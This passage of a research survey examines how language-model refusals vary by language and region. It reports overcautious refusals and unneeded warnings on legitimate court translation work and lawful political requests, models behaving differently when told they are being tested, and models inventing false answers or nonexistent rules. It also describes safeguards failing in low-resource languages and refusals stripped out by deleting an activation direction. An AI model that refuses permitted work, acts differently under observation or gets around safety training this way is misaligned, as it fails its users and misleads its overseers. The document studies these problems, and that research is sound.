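Measured refusal rates also depend on which model judges the responses. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Llama refused 57.0 per cent of harmful prompts in Japanese and 50.5 per cent in Korean. With PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation model, both figures were above 95 per cent. PolyGuard does not cover the low-resource languages, but another moderation model, Qwen3Guard, covers four of the six. For every model, the average refusal rate it measured on harmful prompts in those four languages was within four points of GPT-4o-mini's. The drop in refusals in low-resource languages therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although a comparison between two particular languages might.

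### Larger and newer models

These three models are small and date from 2024. Evidence on larger models is less complete and does not always show the same pattern. In *LSR* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala. With only 14 prompts per language, one reply changes the rate by about seven points, so the ranking of the four African languages is uncertain, but the difference between English and Igala is too large to be explained by one or two replies.

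*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) covers English and five Indian languages. Some prompts looked like ordinary use, and others stated that they were part of a test. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models refused in English and Kannada.

| Model | English, ordinary use | Kannada, ordinary use | English, stated test | Kannada, stated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
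| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 63.8 | 91.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 65.8 | 84.4 | 88.4 |

In ordinary use, the two Qwen models refused less in Kannada than in English, but Gemma refused more. Gemma may be more careful in Kannada, or it may refuse more prompts of every kind, as the small Qwen model seemed to do in Yoruba. The figures cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show which. A fourth model, Sarvam-M, from an Indian developer, refused at similar rates in all the languages reported for it, between 76.9 and 82.4 per cent.

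Government AI institutes from several countries ran a joint test in ten languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varied by type of harm. They also pointed out that some replies gave harmful instructions together with a warning. A language's score can depend on whether such replies count as refusals. In the 23-language study, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count them as answers.

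The documents that companies publish with their leading models give less detail about languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, 94.67 per cent of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, meaning that it declined or safely redirected the user, and that it refused none of the benign requests. On the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 99.53 per cent of replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.34 per cent of benign requests.

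Those figures pool Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is in the bottom tier of the 23-language study. If the languages have equal weight, a 20-point shortfall in one would lower the pooled figure by only about three points. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model. Neither document shows how a frontier model handles harmful requests in Khmer or Yoruba.

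Anthropic's figures also come from single requests. *PowerBench* describes a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski in which language significantly affected harmful output in longer conversations but not in single requests. Single-request tests could therefore miss some of the effect of language.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm without acting on it. The reply can look the same in both cases, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. At a given layer of the network, a prompt x produces a long list of these numbers, h(x). The researchers averaged the lists over harmful prompts to get μ_H and over harmless prompts to get μ_N. They then took the difference and scaled it to a length of one:

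v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

This is the harmfulness direction, which points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one. A prompt's harmfulness score is its projection onto that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding the results. A prompt whose activations lie further towards the harmful side gets a higher score.

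The researchers computed v from the ten high-resource languages alone and then scored prompts in the other thirteen. They measured separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Some models separated the prompts well in languages where they seldom refused.

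In all three models, however, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. To see why this matters, suppose that harmless English prompts score about 2, harmful ones score about 8, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If harmless Khmer prompts score about 1 and harmful ones about 4, the score still separates them, but the harmful prompts never reach 5, so the model answers them.

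To check that the direction affects refusal, Aziz and colleagues added multiples of v to Qwen's activations while it was processing harmful prompts. Qwen then refused more of the prompts, though still not all of them. Prompts in the lower tiers required a larger multiple, as one would expect if they started further below the range that leads to refusal.

Two other results fit this account. *PowerBench* summarises a study of four open models in which the activations for harmful prompts in four African languages reflected the prompts' meaning but did not trigger the refusal mechanism the models had learned in English. The Kannada results also suggest that models can recognise harm without acting on it. Qwen3-32B refused 63.8 per cent of harmful Kannada prompts in ordinary use and 88.9 per cent when the prompt mentioned a test. Mentioning a test does not improve the model's Kannada, so the model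 probably recognised that many of the requests it had answered were harmful. The mention may instead have made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

The harmfulness direction might partly track alarming words rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless prompts also differed in topic and style. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions from Alpaca. Aziz and colleagues tried two other collections of harmful prompts, one with translations by native speakers and one with risks specific to Indonesia. A classifier based on Gemma's activations reached balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902 on these, but the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca.

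Classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where requests are worded less directly than those about weapons. A polite request for a message from a bank also contains no alarming words. The separation shows that the models contain some usable information about harm in low-resource languages, though they may be detecting a dangerous topic rather than the user's intent.

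### Recalibrating the threshold

If harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, a classifier can keep the same direction and change only the threshold above which it counts a prompt as harmful. A threshold is a single number, so a few examples can be enough to set it. In the invented example, a harmful Khmer prompt scoring 4 and a harmless one scoring 1 would suggest a threshold of about 2.5 instead of 5.

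With real prompts, one or two examples of each kind in the target language often improved the classifier. When Aziz and colleagues used the same examples to compute a new direction for the language, the result was usually worse. A direction has thousands of entries, and averaging over two or three prompts estimates them poorly.

Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped a classifier detect harmful prompts in others. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when the classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 when the examples and the test were in the same language and 0.908 when they were in different languages. The shift in Gemma's scores therefore seems to be much the same across these languages. For Llama, F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.628, so its shift varies more.

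Aziz and colleagues then built a fix that, unlike multilingual safety training, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A classifier that uses ten related directions checks each prompt, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activations before the model replies. They measured success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

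| Model | No repair | Calibrated on high-resource languages only | With 32 examples of each kind in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models' average refusal rate rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent for harmful prompts and from about 10 to 12.7 per cent for harmless ones. Llama did worse than with no repair when the calibration used only high-resource languages, so it seems to need some examples from the target language.

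The remaining failures differed between models. For Gemma, 93.7 per cent were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. For Qwen, 67.8 per cent were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model still didn't refuse. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6 per cent of harmful prompts, yet more than half of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. Since garbled text counts as a non-refusal, Qwen's Amharic may simply be too poor for a recognisable refusal, which a new threshold would not fix.

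### The case for weak understanding

Earlier researchers had attributed the gap to models understanding too little of a language to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues reject this as a complete explanation, but some of their own data support it. They gave the repaired and unrepaired models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The unrepaired models scored between 23.0 and 34.5 per cent, while guessing among the four options would score 25. Models with such scores probably miss much of the meaning of a complicated request, even if they can tell that it concerns weapons. The questions are also a poor test of whether the repair harmed the models' abilities, because the unrepaired models showed little ability to begin with.

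*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides stronger evidence for weak understanding. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B in English, Yoruba, Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The model refused most harmful requests in English and Belarusian but answered most of them in the other three languages. Ivanova used silhouette scores to measure how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts. These scores are higher when prompts lie closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, and below 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

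A refusal direction's effect in other languages depended on how well the model refused in the language it came from. Directions from English and Belarusian influenced refusal in most of the languages tested, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect in any language, including their own. This makes sense if the model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir, because the difference between two nearly equal averages is mostly noise. Adding the English direction raised refusal of harmful requests to nearly 100 per cent in Belarusian but only to a little under 60 per cent in Bashkir and Tajik.

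The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A silhouette score depends on overall distances between prompts, which also reflect topic and wording, so two groups can overlap by this measure and still differ consistently along one direction. The layer also matters. Bashkir's direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around 20 to 25, but Ivanova took the main measurements at layer 30, so some of the information that seems to be missing may be present in other layers.

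Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one. In the 23-language study, a smaller Qwen model refused 67.0 per cent of harmful prompts in Persian, while the larger one in Ivanova's study refused fewer than 10 per cent in Tajik. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges and no native Tajik speaker checked the translations. Still, it suggests that a change of alphabet can leave a model unable to use what it learned in a nearly identical language.

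Weak understanding probably explains much of the failure in Bashkir and Tajik. A shifted refusal threshold is a better explanation in Swahili, where Gemma refused 86.2 per cent of harmful prompts before repair and 96.7 per cent after it. Neither study asked the models to explain the requests, which would have shown more directly how much they understood.

### Harmless prompts in English and Swahili

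Over-refusal can also change with language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete sentences about social groups. They combined 50 openings, such as "A [person] is known for", with descriptions of people by race, religion, age and six other characteristics, then machine-translated the resulting 4,900 prompts into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.

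Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8 per cent for "Black person", 11.8 per cent for "Asian person" and 8.9 per cent for "Jewish person". These figures look like shares of the 169 refusals (30, 20 and 15 prompts), because each description had 50 prompts and its refusal rate would therefore be a multiple of 2 per cent. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person and completed all 50 in Swahili.

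Weak command of Swahili probably doesn't explain the difference in refusals. The sentences GPT-5.2 completed in Swahili contained stereotypes about as often as those in English (44.8 per cent against 43.4), so the model could presumably identify the groups they were about. Native speakers did find translation errors, including an invented word for "Sikh". A mistranslated description could remove whatever prompts the refusal, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that translation quality has nothing to do with the difference. But it is hard to believe that mistranslation had this effect in all 169 cases.

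GPT-5.2 therefore seems to respond to English words for these groups, so the words act as a regional proxy for whatever norm about stereotypes OpenAI intended. The study covers only two languages, so it can't show whether English itself is the trigger. GPT-5.2 might also refuse the same prompts in German or French, in which case the difference would be between well-resourced languages and the rest.

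Zhang and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model. They translated its activations at each layer into the words it was closest to predicting. When the prompt was in Swahili, the English word for the group rarely ranked near the top, and the predictions for the two languages diverged further in later layers. They took this as a sign of separate representations. But a model can represent an idea without being close to predicting the English word for it. Results from such a small model are also weak evidence about GPT-5.2.

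Some people would want a model to decline a prompt such as "A Black person tends to", which invites a generalisation, so GPT-5.2's English refusals were not necessarily mistakes. Whichever policy is better, the model was inconsistent, because it refused such prompts in English but answered them in Swahili. On race and ethnicity, 39.2 per cent of its English completions and 51.2 per cent of its Swahili ones contained a stereotype. The refusals may account for most of that gap. The published statistics imply about 600 race and ethnicity prompts in each language, and if the judge counted refusals as replies without a stereotype, leaving them out would raise the English figure to about 47 per cent.

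GPT-4o made the opposite error on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models refused 400 questions asked in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 (0.44 per cent), 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. It may have interpreted the questions less reliably in those languages, though the paper does not test this. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused about 2 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Over-refusal can thus rise or fall in Swahili, depending on the model and on what triggers its refusals.

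### Court rulings in four languages

Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 100 of the most severe passages in the court's published criminal rulings. Each passage appears in German, French, Italian and English, and the 5,200 prompts vary the languages of the passage, the instruction and the requested output. Five open models answered every prompt three times.

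Three of the models almost never refused, but Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.4 per cent of translation requests and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 7.0 per cent. Whether these two refused depended on the language they were asked to translate into.

| Refusals by output language, translation | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
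| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |

Language also affected how often some models did the task but added a warning about the content, which a clerk then has to remove. A count of refusals leaves these cases out. Gemma 4 31B added a warning to 41.2 per cent of its translations into English, but to between 20 and 23 per cent of those into the other languages. Apertus 70B added one to 20.4 per cent of its translations into English and to at most 5.7 per cent of those into any other language.

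All four languages are in the top resource tier of the 23-language study, so weak command of a language is unlikely to explain the refusals. English wording doesn't explain them either, since Llama refused most often when asked to write French and GPT-OSS refused least often when asked to write English. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that each developer's safety training covered the languages unevenly, which would fit the differences between models, but they did not test this.

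Random differences between runs accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in whether models refused or added a warning, as the same model could refuse a prompt on one run and complete it on the next. Machine translation could also have made a passage milder or harsher. Many people would want a public chatbot to refuse some of this material, so these refusals are errors only because the user is a court clerk with a legitimate reason to ask.

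Another comparison avoids the translation problem. An instruction to translate a German passage into French can be written in German, the language of the passage, or in French, the language of the output. Llama and GPT-OSS both refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage, with odds ratios of about 1.6 and 2.6 respectively. If a model refused 5 per cent of requests with the instruction in the output language, these ratios would mean refusal rates of about 8 and 12 per cent with the instruction in the language of the passage.

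Perhaps a prompt written entirely in one language looks more like the harmful requests in safety training, while a mixture of languages makes it clearer that the user wants a translation. But the passage, the task and the requested output are the same in both versions, so the language of the instruction is not a good reason for the model to change its answer.

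## Political refusals that follow the developer's country

The refusals in the Swiss court test were probably side effects of safety training, but on political subjects a developer may want its model to refuse, or the law may require it. Since August 2023, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and barred them from producing content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services that could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

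If a company trains a model to follow such rules, the model is following the norm its developer intended when it refuses, whether or not that norm is good. The refusals reflect a regional proxy only if nobody meant the model to treat one country's politics differently.

### The same request in different cities

For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that trained models on mixtures of American opinions, wrote 72 political requests covering 18 policies. Each request had three versions that differed only in the place: Chinese cities, cities in a democracy such as France or the United States, or invented cities such as Riverton and Oakvale. The user, "an ordinary citizen", wanted help either organising a lawful, peaceful action, such as a petition or a sit-in, or writing an essay on their own. Half of the requests supported the government's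 policy and half opposed it.

The researchers tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | Chinese cities | Foreign cities | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
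| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign cities was 38 points for Doubao, which refused many requests wherever they were set, and between 58 and 79 points for the other three Chinese models. The models treated invented cities much like foreign ones, so they were reacting to China rather than to place names in general.

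The American models' refusals were also almost entirely about China. The published figures imply that they refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise against a Chinese government policy, about a quarter of the requests to organise in favour of one, and hardly any of the requests for essays. They refused no requests about the cities outside China, which included Washington, Chicago and Boston, so the experiment gives no evidence that they protect their own government. But a petition in Chicago is uncontroversial, and a fair test of American models would need subjects on which American companies face legal or political pressure.

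Organising a sit-in is riskier in Hangzhou than in Brussels, and a good assistant might say so. That risk could explain a warning, and perhaps some of the American refusals, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek refused 65 of its 72 requests about China. Only 18 of the 72 asked for an essay supporting the government, so it must have refused at least 11 of those.

### Organising and opinion

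Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could lead to collective action. Liu and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the models. On average, the Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests for essays. Even when the request supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6 per cent for essays to 53.7 per cent for organising. For matching non-political requests, such as one about a charity book drive, the refusal rate was only about 8 percentage points higher for organising.

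The results behind these averages differed widely between companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 percentage points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen and 19 in Kimi, but made almost no difference in DeepSeek. The models also refused 42 per cent of the essays that criticised a government, so they were less selective than the censors in the earlier research. A developer has a reason to prefer a broad rule if it risks a penalty for one forbidden answer but none for an unnecessary refusal.

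General comparisons between the two countries' models are less reliable. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of plainly harmful requests, such as requests for help rigging an election, and the American models refused 64.7 per cent. But GPT-5.5 refused more of them than DeepSeek did, and much of the difference came from Gemini, which refused only 20.7 per cent.

### Refusal and deflection

A model can withhold help without openly refusing, for instance by giving a vague, heavily qualified answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign cities fell from 62 points to about 18. An auditor who counted only refusals might conclude that these models treat Chinese politics much more evenly in Chinese than in English.

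However, deflections of this kind made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent of those in English, and they were concentrated on requests about China. Counting them as failures to help widens the Chinese-language gap to about 32 points and leaves the English gap unchanged. Deflection therefore accounts for about a third of the difference between the languages, and the rest is unexplained.

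The 32-point figure may also be too high. The coding rules counted answers that only referred users to official channels as refusals, so the deflections in the 23 per cent gave at least some of the help requested, and some users may have found them useful. Two AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

Counting refusals also misses false answers. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to their questions were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for GPT models. They treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but acknowledge that a model with little information about a subject may make something up.

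### Whether the models understood the requests

Weak command of a language probably explains many failures to refuse harmful requests in languages such as Bashkir, but it can't explain why a model writes an essay about life in Lyon and declines to write the same essay about Wuhan. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models refused critical essays because they mistook them for attempts to organise people. They showed the models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one's potential for collective action.

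DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified every request, and correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the political essays as not mobilising anyone. Yet in the English experiment, the same models had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way, ranging from 7.9 per cent for Kimi to 35.1 per cent for DeepSeek. The models could distinguish opinion from organising, but their refusals did not consistently follow that distinction.

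Doubao refused even to classify 61 of the 72 prompts about political organising in China, but it classified all the non-political ones. It is therefore unknown whether Doubao can make the distinction in the Chinese cases.

The result makes inability an unlikely explanation for the other three models' broad refusals, but doesn't show what caused them. The developers may have written a broad rule, or refusals trained on a few forbidden subjects may have spread to related ones.

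### Questions about political figures

An earlier study covered more countries. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Refusals made up 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 replies. The table shows where they were most common.

| Model and developer's country | Prompt language with most refusals | Figures refused most |
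|---|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT, Russia | Russian | Born in Russia |
| DeepSeek and Qwen, China | Arabic | Born in China |
| Mistral, France | Arabic | No home pattern reported |
| Claude and GPT-4o, United States | Chinese | No home pattern reported |
| Gemini with default safety filters, United States | High in every language | Born in the United States and other developed countries |

Only the Russian models fit the simple explanation that developers restrict talk about their own country's politicians in their own country's language. DeepSeek and Qwen fit half of it. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, refused few questions about Chinese figures, but it more often left out facts that most other models mentioned. The evidence on omissions is weak because the models' answers about people born in China rarely agreed, and on the question of crimes they agreed for only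 9 of the 57 people.

Training text may explain why Claude and GPT-4o refuse more often in Chinese. China's rules for AI services are an unlikely reason. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt used Simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China, but not when it used Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The difference suggests that the models learned the avoidance from mainland text. But GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions about Chinese politics, so it does not generally avoid the subject in Chinese.

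The Arabic results may have little to do with politics. In some of the replies counted as refusals, the model could not identify the person, and in one, Gemini pointed out that two famous people shared the name. Names may be harder for a model to recognise in Arabic script. If so, the refusals reflect gaps in knowledge, but the study doesn't break these cases down by language.

### Policy or unintended learning

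The form of a refusal gives some evidence of its origin. Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model writes itself. Error messages came only from DeepSeek and Gemini, and canned replies came only from the two Russian models and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan. Both types suggest that someone installed a filter around the model. By this standard, Google's restrictions on political figures are as deliberate as those of the Russian companies, even if Google meant its filter for general safety. Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to interpret, because training can produce them with or without a political rule.

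Pan and Xu tested nine models, mostly from 2023, to try to separate the effect of government rules from other causes of refusal. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, and the five others refused at most 2.8 per cent. The language of the prompt mattered much less than the developer's country, which suggests that censored Chinese text was not the main cause. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused the least of the four.

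This evidence suggests that policy explains the refusals but does not prove it, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. A model that has learned from Chinese text to avoid a subject may avoid it in English too, which weakens the comparison between languages. ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness just as well as its release date does.

Censored text can affect a model even when its developer sets no rule. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared simple classifiers that used text from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with others that used Chinese Wikipedia. One headline was about Taiwan's president wishing democracy for Hong Kong. The Baidu classifier labelled it negative, while human readers and the Wikipedia classifier labelled it positive.

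Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), found a similar effect in chatbots. After they trained a Llama 2 model further on 6,400 news texts scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, according to Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship and AI models (2026). GPT-4o's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English in 84 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Opus's in 88.2 per cent. Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the chatbots. The study measured how favourable the answers were, so it doesn't show that state media also teaches models to refuse.

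However, American models do refuse unevenly. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in English from Australia for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about places that punish such criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones. The rates were 59 and 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 and 0 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

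Claude wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. It sometimes said it would not criticise any political leader, although it did criticise Trump and King Charles. It also refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other free places. Learning each country's speech laws would not explain the refusals about Taiwan. Claude may instead associate anything close to Chinese politics with danger.

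### What outsiders could check

If a developer has published a model's parameters, researchers can run the model on their own computers. Any refusals that remain are part of the model, while those that disappear came from a filter on the company's service and are almost certainly deliberate. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which DeepSeek R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output, so they don't depend on a filter alone.

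Comparing the finished model with its base model could help identify the training stage at which the avoidance began. Base models seldom refuse anything, so researchers would need to look at how the base model continues a passage on a subject such as a protest in Beijing. If it already avoids the subject, pretraining text is a likely cause. If the avoidance appears only after post-training, the developer may have taught it, but it may also have spread from examples about violence or come from another company's chat logs.

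If refusals closely matched the subjects named in a regulation, that would suggest policy as the cause, especially if they began soon after the regulation took effect and affected several developers at once. Refusals that extend to harmless subjects would suggest that the model had learned more than anyone intended. DeepSeek, for instance, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

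Models' explanations are not good evidence, because models can cite rules that don't exist. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has shaped an answer. For Claude's flyers, Anthropic could say whether it has a rule about heads of state and release the training examples that concern them. A written rule that singled out the king of Thailand would show that Anthropic intended Claude to treat him differently, while a general rule that Claude applied only to some leaders would suggest that Claude learned the distinction by accident.

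## Training methods that separate norms from regions

A developer who finds that a model refuses to write a fake bank message in English but writes it in Khmer can train the model to treat the two languages alike. The same training may lead the model to give everyone the same advice about greetings. Rewarding answers that differ by language may improve the advice about greetings, but it may also teach the model to be lenient about fraud in languages where the raters were lenient. Intended norms, such as refusing to help with fraud, should hold in every language, while local norms, such as how to greet people, should vary with place, but a model usually learns both from the same examples and scores.

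### Shared knowledge and local knowledge

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured this conflict for knowledge. Cross-lingual alignment makes a model represent a sentence and its translation similarly, so that it can use in Korean what it learned in English. This helps with questions such as what percentage of the body is water. But the right emergency number depends on the country, and a strongly aligned model might give 911 as the answer everywhere.

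The researchers placed each alignment method on a plane with two axes. Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions with the same answers everywhere. Localisation is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in particular regions. They removed the country's name from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer it from the language. The starting point was a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, and the languages were Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Indonesian, Korean and Spanish. They compared four methods:

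- Multilingual instruction tuning trains on 6,000 English instructions and replies, together with machine translations of them.
- Middle-layer alignment also pulls together the model's activations for a sentence and its translation, and pushes apart those for unrelated sentences.
- Cross-lingual optimisation, a relative of DPO, rewards replies in the language of the prompt over the same replies in another language.
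- English steering changes no parameters. While the model runs, it adds the average difference between the activations for English and non-English prompts.

All four methods improved transfer on average, by 2.3 percentage points for middle-layer alignment, 1.9 for cross-lingual optimisation, 0.9 for instruction tuning and 0.3 for English steering. All four also reduced accuracy on BLEnD. Cross-lingual optimisation reduced it the most, by 3.4 points, and instruction tuning the least. The three training methods used the same translated instructions, so the text alone can't explain why two of them reduced accuracy more than the third. As training went on, models also became more likely to answer a non-English question with the option correct for the United States or Britain.

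Some of the local knowledge was still in the models. The researchers computed a "local" direction from the difference between activations for questions with and without a named country. Adding it to the instruction-tuned model raised accuracy on BLEnD from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent. It worked best at layer 28 of 48, while English steering worked best at layer 20, and applying each at its own layer improved both transfer and localisation. Steering didn't undo all the damage, and it helped least in the models with the strongest alignment. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the harmfulness direction reduced refusals most in the middle layers of three other models. A developer might therefore be able to strengthen refusal without disturbing the later layers, where local knowledge seems easiest to reach, but nobody has tested that combination.

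When BLEnD's questions omit country names, a model scores higher if it guesses the country from the language. The researchers used the answers for Spain as the correct ones in Spanish, so a model that gave a user in Mexico City the customs of Madrid would score well. A model that stopped guessing would seem to have lost its local knowledge, even if it answered correctly whenever the user named a country. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the model no longer using language as a proxy for country. The drift towards American and British answers is harder to excuse, because it replaces one guess about the user's country with a worse one.

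### Refusal training in one language or twelve

Developers want refusals of harmful requests to transfer across languages as much as possible. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested how much transfer comes from training in English alone. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. Each item contains a harmful request, a refusal marked as the better reply, and a harmful answer marked as the worse one.

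They started from two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed by finding and deleting the direction in the activations that triggers refusal. They then used DPO on different mixtures of languages to train the models to refuse again. The table gives the attack success rate (the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer), averaged over all 12 languages.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
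|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the larger model, the rate after English-only training was 19.8 per cent in Slovenian and 13.5 per cent in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut these rates to 1.5 and 0.7 per cent. The smaller model showed no such benefit. The paper describes the twelve-language mixture as the best for both models, but its own figures show it was the worst of the four mixtures for the smaller one.

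The twelve-language mixture also has twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the larger model may have improved simply because it saw more refusals. A fairer test would spread 2,889 examples over the twelve languages. The researchers did run one comparison with equal amounts of data, by training copies of the smaller model on one language each. The copy trained on English had attack success rates between 0.4 and 6.2 per cent across the twelve languages. The copy trained on Latvian had a rate of 8.1 per cent in Latvian and 35 per cent in English. The training language therefore matters, and English was the best single choice for this model.

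As a side effect, English-only training made the smaller model much less likely to reply in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Average scores on Global MMLU, which tests general knowledge, barely changed, falling by at most about 0.3 points under any mixture.

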